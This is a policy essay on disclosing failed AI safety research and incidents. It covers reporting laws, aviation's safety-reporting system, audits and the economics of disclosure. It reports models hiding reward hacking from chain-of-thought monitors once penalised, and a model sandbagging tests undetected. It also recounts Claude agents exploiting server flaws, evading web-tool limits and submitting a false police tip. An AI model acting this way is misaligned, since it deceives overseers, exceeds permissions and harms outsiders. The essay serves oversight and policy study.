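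The failed experiments also led to a better test. The most reliable benchmark in Chanin's audit is based on the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues. Two older benchmarks did so badly that Chanin recommends abandoning them. At some settings, their scores fell as an autoencoder received more training.

### Google's accidental penalty

In the other case, a model came to mention less of its reward hacking during a Google training run. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. They cite the outcome as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes there. The finding matters to other developers because they could make the same mistake, and because chain-of-thought monitoring is already weakening, according to OpenAI's Pachocki.

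In Google's summary, openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but that figure makes more sense as a drop in the use of hacking-related words. In the passage from Google's safety report that Cheng quotes, the 61 percent refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared, while a separate measure, the signs of hacking in the model's solutions, rose by 26 percent. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently. If the total rose by 26 percent and the silent share rose to 36.4 percent, it took 126 at the end, about 46 of them silently and 80 openly. Openly discussed shortcuts would then have fallen by only about 10 percent, while silent ones roughly quadrupled. With the same silent shares, a 61 percent fall in openly discussed shortcuts would have cut the total by almost half, which doesn't fit the 26 percent rise.

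Unlike the autoencoder notes, this case includes a comparison that isolates the cause. In a similar run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks at a roughly constant rate. That makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the model's silence about them.

There is less detail on the other items. Nobody meant to run the experiment, so nobody made a claim in advance, and registration could not have helped. Nobody tried to make the penalty work either, so a team that did might find a version that does less damage. The quoted passage mentions no positive control, which could involve planting some silent shortcuts and checking that the analysis finds them. The training run was small and not part of any production model, and the passage does not give the model's size.

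The passage also gives percentages without the number of shortcuts behind them. Even with only 100 shortcuts at each end, though, a rise from 11 to 36 percent would be far too large to attribute to chance. The bigger problem is that the figures come from one run, and another run might behave differently.

The result is convincing enough as a warning for developers to act on, since they can easily avoid the mistake by not penalizing the reasoning. But because the mistake is so easy to avoid, the result is weak grounds for a slowdown.

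### A one-page template

The table applies the template to the DeepMind result. "Missing" marks information that is not in the notes, and "suggested" marks an entry the team did not write.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | A detector built on a few autoencoder components copes better with unfamiliar disguises than a linear probe |
| Result | Failed. The probe scored above 0.999, and the autoencoder detectors scored lower |
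| Effort | Retraining and several kinds of fine-tuning; detectors with 1 to 50 components. Staff time and computing power: missing |
| Baselines | A linear probe on the model's original activity, and another on the autoencoder's reconstruction |
| Positive control | The probe shows that the task is possible. A task that a good autoencoder should win: missing |
| Model and scale | Gemma 2 9B, chat version, layer 20; 4,046 training and 3,850 final test requests. Evidence from larger models: missing |
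| Uncertainty | Differences between fine-tuning methods were within the noise. Error margin on the main comparison: missing |
| Possible bias | The team used autoencoders to clean the data, which probably helped the probe |
| Not covered | Finding unknown concepts; tasks without labelled examples |
| What would reverse it | The team's version: significant progress on the tool's core problems. Suggested: a detector with 20 or fewer components that matches the probe on new disguises, in two separate tests |

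The entry on possible bias is worth copying. While cleaning the data, the team noticed that one autoencoder component responded to question marks. Only the harmless requests contained questions, so a detector could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The team fixed the data before the final comparison. If the autoencoder hadn't revealed the flaw, the probe might have learned to rely on question marks too and done worse.

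### Common faults

Reports of failure are often vague about what failed. One tool's failure on one model does not show that "interpretability does not work," and a rival can dismiss that claim by pointing to any success. "Challenges remain" is no better, because no result could contradict it. The DeepMind notes mostly avoid this problem. Their main finding is that autoencoders did worse than linear probes on a specific task, and the team presents its broader doubts about autoencoders as speculation.

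Leaving out how much effort went into the attempt is an easier mistake to make, and even the DeepMind notes omit it. Researchers may not have tracked their hours, or may be embarrassed by how few there were, but a rough figure would be enough.

The most tempting fault is to recast a failure as a partial success. The DeepMind team reported one positive result from its failed project, which was that autoencoders find flaws in safety data. It could have written a cheerful and accurate paper about that result alone. If Google had reported only the 61 percent fall, its accident would have looked like an improvement in the model's behaviour. Drug companies did much the same when they built articles around whichever measure had turned out well. If a team has registered its success criterion, readers can at least compare the headline with what the team set out to show.

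## Reporting to other developers and to governments

A developer can tell people outside the company about a failure by posting a write-up online, as the DeepMind team did. But a company with more damaging news may keep quiet unless somebody requires it to report or makes reporting safe.

Anyone designing a reporting system faces four choices. The first is whether reporting is mandatory or voluntary. A mandatory system reaches companies that would rather hide bad news, but it needs a definition of what they must report, and they have little reason to report anything else. A voluntary system can accept any kind of report, but only from companies willing to make one. The second choice is whether reports are public, so that everyone can learn from them, or confidential, which encourages frankness. The third is whether the authorities protect people who report their own mistakes or punish them.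 Punishment discourages carelessness, but it also discourages reporting. The fourth is whether to collect only cases of actual harm or also near misses, in which harm could easily have followed but did not. Near misses are more common than accidents, and people find them easier to admit because nobody got hurt.

### How pilots report their mistakes

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew narrowly missed a mountain while approaching an airport near Washington. The pilots told their company, but United had no way to share the warning with other airlines (NASA, 2021). In December, TWA Flight 514 hit the same mountain, and all 92 people on board died. A developer that doesn't tell its rivals that a safety method failed leaves them in a similar position to the TWA crew, unaware of a danger that another company has already found.

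The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, started a safety reporting programme in May 1975. But pilots had good reason not to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA "recognized that its regulatory and enforcement roles would discourage" people from trusting the programme, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. In April 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, began receiving the reports instead.

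The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is voluntary and confidential, and it accepts near misses. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker sends it to NASA.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can send a warning, with identifying details removed, to an organisation able to fix the problem.
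3. The analysts combine reports of the same event and choose some for closer study. They may telephone the reporter with questions.
4. NASA returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name and the date, which the reporter keeps as proof of filing. It then removes all other identifying details and destroys the original.
5. The anonymous version enters a public database.

NASA therefore knows who sent a report for just long enough to ask questions about it.

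The FAA may not use a report to punish anyone, under a federal regulation quoted by NASA (2016), and it may not ask NASA for names, according to the FAA. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still put the violation on record, but it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. To qualify, the person must also have gone five years without the FAA finding them in violation, and must have filed the report within ten days of the violation or of the date when they noticed it or should have noticed it. Crimes and accidents get no protection. Under the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, an older version of the rules, NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the names still attached.

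The system received about 400 reports a month early on and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. One alert in 2023 concerned confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the markings met the standards but said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. A system that collected only accident reports would probably have missed the confusing markings.

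NASA cannot order anyone to fix a problem, so it has to rely on airports, airlines and the FAA to cooperate. Its data also cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to report. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article, warns that people often treat the data as a valid statistical sample anyway.

Anonymity would be much harder to provide in AI, where a copy of ASRS could hide an engineer's name but probably not the company's. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so a report about a missed altitude seldom reveals who was flying. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) counts roughly five frontier developers. A rival that guessed at random which of them had sent an anonymous report would be right about one time in five, and any detail about the model or the test would improve its chances.

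### Where AI developers report now

AI developers have four main channels for reporting to governments and each other. Developers report "critical safety incidents" to the state of California under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines. The fourth channel is a private agreement to share safety information among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum announced in March 2025 that its members had signed the agreement.

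| Channel | What to report | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises such a risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public-records requests; the state may share reports with other officials | Up to $1 million |
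| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents; some key definitions match California's | 72 hours | New York's Department of Financial Services | Filed with the state, where a new office can write further rules | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
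| Frontier Model Forum agreement (in force) | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities | None announced | Other member companies | Stays among the members | None announced |

The figure for the California penalty comes from BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, and those for the New York penalties come from AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. SB 53 defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of such a company's revenue. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe the EU €300 million.

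As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have overridden either state law. In June, OpenAI proposed that Congress copy the state laws into a federal one and then prevent states from enforcing their own. Khan warns that if Congress removed the state laws before the federal system was ready, there would be a period when neither worked. New York has allowed for a smoother transition, in which its new office may accept federal rules as an alternative for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* adds that those rules need not require a report to New York. In September, the heads of leading AI companies signed an agreement with President Trump to police themselves. Hutchinson (2026), in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, reports that Trump called it "morally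 binding", which suggests that it has no legal force.

The Forum's agreement is the only arrangement under which developers share information directly with rivals, and it depends on the members' goodwill. California may pass reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), but the law does not provide for sharing them with other developers. From 2027 the state is due to publish a yearly summary of the incidents with the names removed. A developer deciding whether to start its next training run would get that information late and without much detail.

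### Why most failed research goes unreported

All three laws define a reportable event mainly by the harm it causes, and a failed safety experiment usually harms nobody. In California's law, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.

One part of SB 53 does come close to covering alignment research. A developer must report a model that uses deceptive techniques to get around its controls or monitoring, even if nobody gets hurt. This applies only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exception for evaluations is sensible, because otherwise every test that found such deception would be treated as an emergency. But it leaves out much of the best evidence, since researchers look for deception mainly in evaluations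 of that kind.

None of the failures described so far fits the definition well. Neither DeepMind's autoencoder results nor Google's accidental penalty is known to have harmed anyone, and the decline of chain-of-thought monitoring is gradual, so the 15-day reporting period would have no start date. A developer could have all three problems and not have to file an incident report with California.

Other parts of SB 53 may reveal some failures. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It must also send the state a confidential summary, usually every three months, of the risks from using its models internally. Its published safety framework must cover the danger that a model gets around oversight. If monitoring has become unreliable, an honest developer ought to mention it in its summary. The law also forbids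 materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer can keep a failure private, but it could break the law by telling the public that the failed safeguard was working.

These duties depend heavily on the developer's own judgement, because each company writes its own framework and chooses its own tests. They also cover models and their risks, so a method that failed in the laboratory and was never used in a product would not appear in the reports.

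*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a broader system. Developers would report near misses, safety evaluation results, their alignment techniques, and cases where their risk management failed. These reports would go to governments, independent experts and other developers, but only governments would receive commercially sensitive details, such as how a company trains its models. A developer would have to contribute its own reports to receive those of other developers.

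Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that an alignment technique can make a model both safer and more capable, in which case it is unclear whether developers should share it with rivals. Failed techniques raise this problem less often. Reciprocal sharing also gives a developer nothing if its rivals refuse to join, and any exchange of research between competitors must comply with antitrust law.

Broader rules would still need to define what must be reported. Khan notes that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, and four years later there was no settled definition of a reportable incident. "Failed safety research" would be harder to define, because most experiments fall short of someone's expectations. A narrower rule could require a report whenever a developer finds that a safeguard named in its published framework works materially worse than the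 framework claims. That would cover a developer whose framework relied on chain-of-thought monitoring that had stopped working well. It would not cover the autoencoder results, which DeepMind published voluntarily.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four groups of cases in which Claude models acted on real websites in ways that nobody intended. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the break-ins it had disclosed in July and September.

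In the most embarrassing case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved killings and filled in the tip form for a murder, claiming to have seen someone who matched "the description" near the scene. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid filling in forms.

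The tip went to spam and never reached a detective. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hutchinson. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic told them 81 days after the tip, and 72 of those days had passed before it noticed anything.

Neither California's 15-day limit nor New York's 72-hour limit would have applied, even if Haiku counts as a frontier model, because nobody died, no catastrophe followed, and the model did not deceive Anthropic to escape its control. If they had applied, the nine days would have met California's limit and missed New York's by six days. The case does not fit the EU's list of harms either. In aviation it would have been an ordinary near miss, and well worth reporting because other developers could easily have left the same gap in their instructions.

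A shorter deadline could not have shortened the first 72 days by much, because a deadline that counts from discovery does not limit how long the developer takes to find the incident. Anthropic's earlier incidents had the same problem on a larger scale. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes first searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and finding three break-ins. The search missed some transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation group. They contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

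It therefore took about seven months to notice the fourth break-in, and preparing for an outside review helped to uncover it. The aviation rule handles slow detection better, because its ten-day deadline can run from when the person should have noticed the problem. An AI version would need to set how often a developer must search its records. How often a company searches hundreds of millions of transcripts depends on the cost as much as on the company's honesty.

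Other developers could still use Anthropic's report to check their own records for submitted forms and for what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which a model that cannot finish a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. They could also compare remedies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, and *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Anthropic's report left out the names of most organisations and some technical details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organisations' systems.

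One disclosure had already led to another that summer. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic found its first three break-ins because it reviewed its records after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident. This is good evidence that developers pay attention to each other's incidents. Anthropic learned of the incident without any of the legal channels because OpenAI's announcement was public. If OpenAI had sent the same facts to a state office in confidence, Anthropic might not have looked.

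Freedman and Hadfield, who favour independent checks on AI companies, argue that the public knows of these events only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is true of the Philadelphia case, where the police did not know that an AI had written to them until Anthropic said so, but slightly too strong for the Hugging Face case, where the victim had noticed the intrusion.

### What a company risks by reporting

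Anthropic exchanged silence that would probably have lasted for a week of bad headlines. A simple calculation shows when a company that cared only about money would do the same. Suppose that disclosing an incident costs it L in fines, lawsuits and lost business. If it says nothing and the facts come out anyway, it pays L plus an extra cost, C, for the cover-up. If the chance of their coming out is p, silence costs p × (L + C) on average. Disclosure is cheaper only when

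p > L / (L + C)

If L and C are both $10 million, the company should disclose when the chance of exposure is above 50 percent. If L stays at $10 million and C is only California's $1 million fine, the chance has to exceed 91 percent. If C stays at $10 million and legal protection cuts L to $1 million, the chance only has to exceed 9 percent.

The numbers are invented, and real companies also disclose out of principle or to earn trust, but the formula shows why failed research is a special case. A break-in has a victim who may notice it, so p can be high, whereas p is close to zero for a failed experiment because it has no victim. Even a very large penalty for hiding the failure then has little effect. Either disclosure has to put almost no burden on the company, or employees have to be able to report the failure themselves. California's SB 53 protects employees who report a violation of the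 law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general or federal authorities. An employee who knew only that a promising method had failed might not qualify. New York's final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Recent lawsuits give companies some reason to think that L is rising. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They want a court to block further development of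 the most advanced models. They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

The November suit probably threatens candour more than the earlier one does. OpenAI could hardly have hidden the Hugging Face incident, but warnings about the future are optional, and a lawyer could reasonably advise an executive to stop giving them. A law protecting incident reports would not help, because it would not cover speeches or essays. Such silence would work against plaintiffs who want AI development to stop, since developers can hardly agree to slow down if none of them will admit in public that there is a reason to. The suit is still only a claim, though, and its effect will depend a good deal on whether a court takes the suit's use of those warnings seriously.

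European regulators may have more influence, because they can impose large fines. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed break-ins by their AI agents during tests. Since August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their makers. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers this kind of testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the companies will have prompted investigations by disclosing something the law did not require them to report.

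The Commission is presumably concerned with the hacking rather than the disclosure, and a regulator should not ignore a break-in because the culprit admitted it. But other developers will notice which companies it investigates first. If the two that disclosed most are also the first to be fined, a third with a similar incident in its records may decide not to disclose it.

### Should the law protect companies that report?

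If a regulator would never have heard about a failure otherwise, it loses nothing by promising not to fine the company that reports it, and it gains the information. Reports to ASRS have grown about twentyfold under such a promise. More flying and easier online forms also contributed to the growth, but pilots would be unlikely to send 100,000 reports a year about their own mistakes to an agency that fined them for it. Protection from fines also suits near misses and failed experiments, where there is no victim to compensate.

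Critics can reply that AI companies may have less reason than pilots to avoid dangerous mistakes. A pilot is on the plane, whereas other people may bear most of the harm from a company's mistake. The company also decides how much to spend on prevention, and if a prompt report cancelled the penalty, reporting failures could be cheaper than preventing them. Confidentiality would make this worse by hiding a company's poor record from its customers. Khan argues that the other duties in OpenAI's federal plan would have force only if companies were liable for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour (a rule that shields a company from legal consequences if it meets set conditions). OpenAI accepts liability on those terms in the plan.

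Aviation's answer was to protect reporters narrowly, and its conditions could be adapted to AI:

| Condition in aviation | Possible version for AI |
|---|---|
| The violation was inadvertent | The developer had not ignored an earlier warning about the same fault |
| No crime or accident | No protection if the system seriously harmed outsiders or broke into their computers |
| No violation found in the past five years | No protection for repeating a failure that the developer had already reported |
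| Report within ten days of when the person noticed or should have noticed | The same, with a minimum schedule for searching transcripts |
| The FAA may not use the report to punish anyone | Regulators may not use the report itself, but may use facts they find elsewhere; victims can still sue |

The condition on repeated violations needs the most change. A developer's models may perform millions of tasks in a week, far more than the number of flights a pilot makes, so almost any large developer would quickly lose a five-year clean record. Counting only repeats of the same fault would be fairer and would give the developer a reason to fix it.

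Under these rules, a developer that reported a failed alignment method would be fully protected from regulators. Anthropic might have escaped any fine for the false tip, provided that regulators thought 72 days was a reasonable time to find the tip. The city of Philadelphia would have kept any right it had to sue. OpenAI would have had no protection over Hugging Face. A company whose safeguards had failed could still worry about losing customers, which no regulator can promise to prevent.

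## Making the report believable without giving away too much

A developer that reports a failure still has to convince its rivals that the failure is real. It helps that a company would rarely invent bad news about its own product, since such news can drive away customers and attract regulators.

A warning is stronger evidence of a failure when developers without that failure would be unlikely to issue it. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a developer's main safeguard has failed. It guesses that 30 percent of developers with such a failure would publish a detailed account of it, and that 3 percent of developers without one would make up an account. Reading such an account should raise the rival's estimate from 50 to 91 percent. A general warning that AI is becoming dangerous is easier to issue. If 60 percent of developers with a failure and 40 percent of those without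 one would issue such a warning, it should raise the estimate only to 60 percent.

A company might have two reasons to issue a warning when nothing has failed. It can persuade investors that its model is powerful by announcing that the model is too powerful to control, and it can use public alarm to build support for safety rules that burden its competitors more. A failed safeguard alone is poor advertising, but companies often report failures and new capabilities together. For example, when OpenAI disclosed that its Astra model could deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors detecting it, the company reported both a weakness in its monitoring and a new skill in its model.

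### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry turns regulation to its own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that established companies often want to be regulated, because rules can keep newcomers out. In AI, a law requiring expensive safety tests might cost Anthropic a small share of its revenue and put a start-up out of business.

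On the morning of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing the development of AI. By evening, leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind had endorsed the essay. The same day, Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

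Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares this suspicion even though he supports regulating AI companies, because he doubts that they should police themselves. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and talks of a $30 trillion market. A company in the lead has an interest in a rule that slows everybody, since it would stay in front. But a leader that expects to pull further ahead gives up more than anyone else by slowing down.

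One reply is that Amodei has repeatedly asked lawmakers to exempt smaller companies that are not at the frontier, according to Lawfare. The Decoder reports that he has also called for mandatory outside testing and a government agency with the power to block or withdraw dangerous models. Anthropic's own models would be among the first it examined. These proposals would do little to protect Anthropic from a small start-up, though they could still hurt a competitor that had just grown large enough for the rules to apply.

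The other reply is that the companies have already paid for their caution, and some of these costs are better evidence than others:

- By late September both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, according to Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. This comes closest to meeting Sacks's dare, because neither company waited for a law. However, both were also dealing with break-ins by their own models, and might have slowed down for that reason alone.
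- OpenAI put off its stock market listing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it had too much safety work to do and could do that work better as a private company. The delay is expensive, but companies postpone listings for many reasons.
- In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because nobody can observe the revenue that Anthropic would otherwise have earned.
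- In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The order may well have cost Anthropic sales. But the department cited unspecified national security concerns, and nothing shows that the company's warnings prompted it.

The companies' disclosures and public statements also hurt them by leading to lawsuits and planned European investigations. Taken together, the harms to the companies make it hard to believe that the warnings are only a lobbying tactic, though an executive can sincerely fear AI and also prefer rules that suit the company.

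Motives matter much less when there is a result to examine. A monitor that misses a third of a model's reward hacking does so whether or not the company that reported it wants new laws. Sacks's charge is therefore weaker against documented failures that somebody else can check than against essays.

### What silence tells a rival

Rivals also have to interpret the silence of developers that publish nothing. Two economists worked out the basic theory in 1981. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Sanford Grossman considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can stay silent but cannot lie, because buyers will find out and can hold the seller to any false claim. In *Good News and Bad News*, Paul Milgrom described a "persuasion game" in which a salesperson chooses which facts to show a buyer, and the buyer knows this. Both found that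 the buyer should assume the worst that is consistent with the facts shown, so the seller does best to reveal everything.

The reasoning works by elimination. Suppose safety methods score from 1 to 5, each score is equally common, and every developer knows its own method's score.

1. If nobody published, rivals would assume that each developer had the average score, 3. Developers with a 4 or a 5 would gain by publishing, so they do.
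2. The average among the silent developers is now 2. A developer with a 3 looks worse than it is, so it publishes too.
3. Only the 1s and 2s are left, with an average of 1.5, and the 2s publish.
4. The developers with a 1 have nothing to gain. They stay silent, and everyone knows why.

In practice people are more trusting than this. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, Alan Mathios (2000) studied salad dressings in American supermarkets. Before nutrition labels became compulsory, every low-fat dressing had one and most of the fattier dressings did not. Sales of the fattiest dressings fell once the law required them to carry labels, so many shoppers had apparently not inferred from a missing label that a dressing was high in fat.

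Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) describes a deeper problem. Grossman and Milgrom assumed that outsiders know the seller has the information. In Dye's model, a manager sometimes has no information and cannot prove it, so companies with bad news can hide among companies with no news. Likewise, an AI developer can easily show the result of a safety test but can hardly show that it never ran one.

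An example with invented numbers shows how much cover this provides. Half of all safety methods fail, 60 percent of developers have tested theirs, and developers publish only good results. Out of 100 developers:

| | Method works | Method fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 30 (publish) | 30 (silent) | 60 |
| Not tested | 20 (silent) | 20 (silent) | 40 |

Of the 70 developers who are silent, 50 have a method that fails, so the probability that a silent developer's method fails is 50/70, or 71 percent. Only 30 of the 70 know that their method fails, so any silent developer can plausibly claim not to have checked.

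In general, if a share f of methods fail and a share t of developers have run the test,

P(fail | silent) = f / [1 − t(1 − f)]

If f is one half, the probability is 56 percent when a fifth of developers have tested and 91 percent when nine tenths have, so a rival can learn almost nothing from silence when testing is rare.

A registry of experiments distinguishes developers that are hiding a failure from those that never ran the test. If it shows that a silent developer ran the test, that developer must be one of the 30 with a failure, and the probability rises to 100 percent. If it shows that the developer did not run the test, the probability falls back to 50 percent.

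Rivals can be 100 percent sure that a silent developer's test failed only if developers publish every success, and AI companies keep some of theirs secret. If 10 of the 30 successful developers said nothing, the registry would show 40 silent developers that had tested, and 30 of them, or 75 percent, would have failed. A registry would also give a developer that suspected its method was bad a reason not to test it, since without a test rivals would put the chance of failure at 50 percent instead of 100. Somebody would have to require developers to run the most important tests.

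### Letting outsiders look

An outsider with access to a company's records can find out both whether a test took place and what it showed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, sort such audits into four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and mostly assesses particular systems | The best current practice in January 2026; recommended for all frontier AI |
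| 2 | The auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements, and examines the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 and 4 | The auditor takes less and less for granted. At level 4 it can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An auditor needs less access to confirm a failure than to confirm that a model is safe. It can confirm an admitted failure by rerunning one test or reading one set of records, but to confirm that there were no failures, it has to look for anything the company might have hidden, which is why the top level is so hard to reach. A developer that wanted to report a failed safeguard could get a useful audit today.

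The auditor must also be independent. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditors and the companies they audit. They also want alternatives to the usual arrangement, in which companies pay for their own audits. They warn that an audit can go out of date within days or weeks as the company changes its systems. Some of the contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out this kind of assessment, so the proposal partly reflects evaluators' own views on how much evaluation is needed.

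In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and their training. Amodei compared the team to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman called the plan a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

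Anthropic acted within about a month. It announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun work with this kind of access. Anthropic cannot veto what the team's six members publish, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can still make them remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, cautioned that access is not enough without expert evaluators and tests that others can repeat.

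OpenAI followed on 16 November with a narrower programme, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to take part. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether training encourages models to subvert their controls, whether tests can bring out this behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it. Transluce has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

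Negative alignment results would be most useful on these questions, but the access has limits that an employee would not face. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he praises the choice of partners and thinks the pilot may satisfy a looser pledge that AI companies made at the White House.

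In the pilot, OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". This term is worth copying because without it, readers could not tell whether a silent evaluator, like a silent developer, had found nothing wrong, had not looked, or had looked but could not disclose the results.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best available example of outside checking. In those reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

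A careful reader can catch weak evidence in a report. In an early review in May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk from models automating research. METR agreed with the claim but found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. A staff survey was too small and too crude to support much, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said that it would probably have rejected the claim based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests.

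METR published its next two assessments in October and November, and they make a revealing pair:

| | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Could misaligned models cause a catastrophe? | How much is AI speeding up Anthropic's own research? |
| What METR could see | The internal version of one risk report | Internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use; about fifteen staff interviews |
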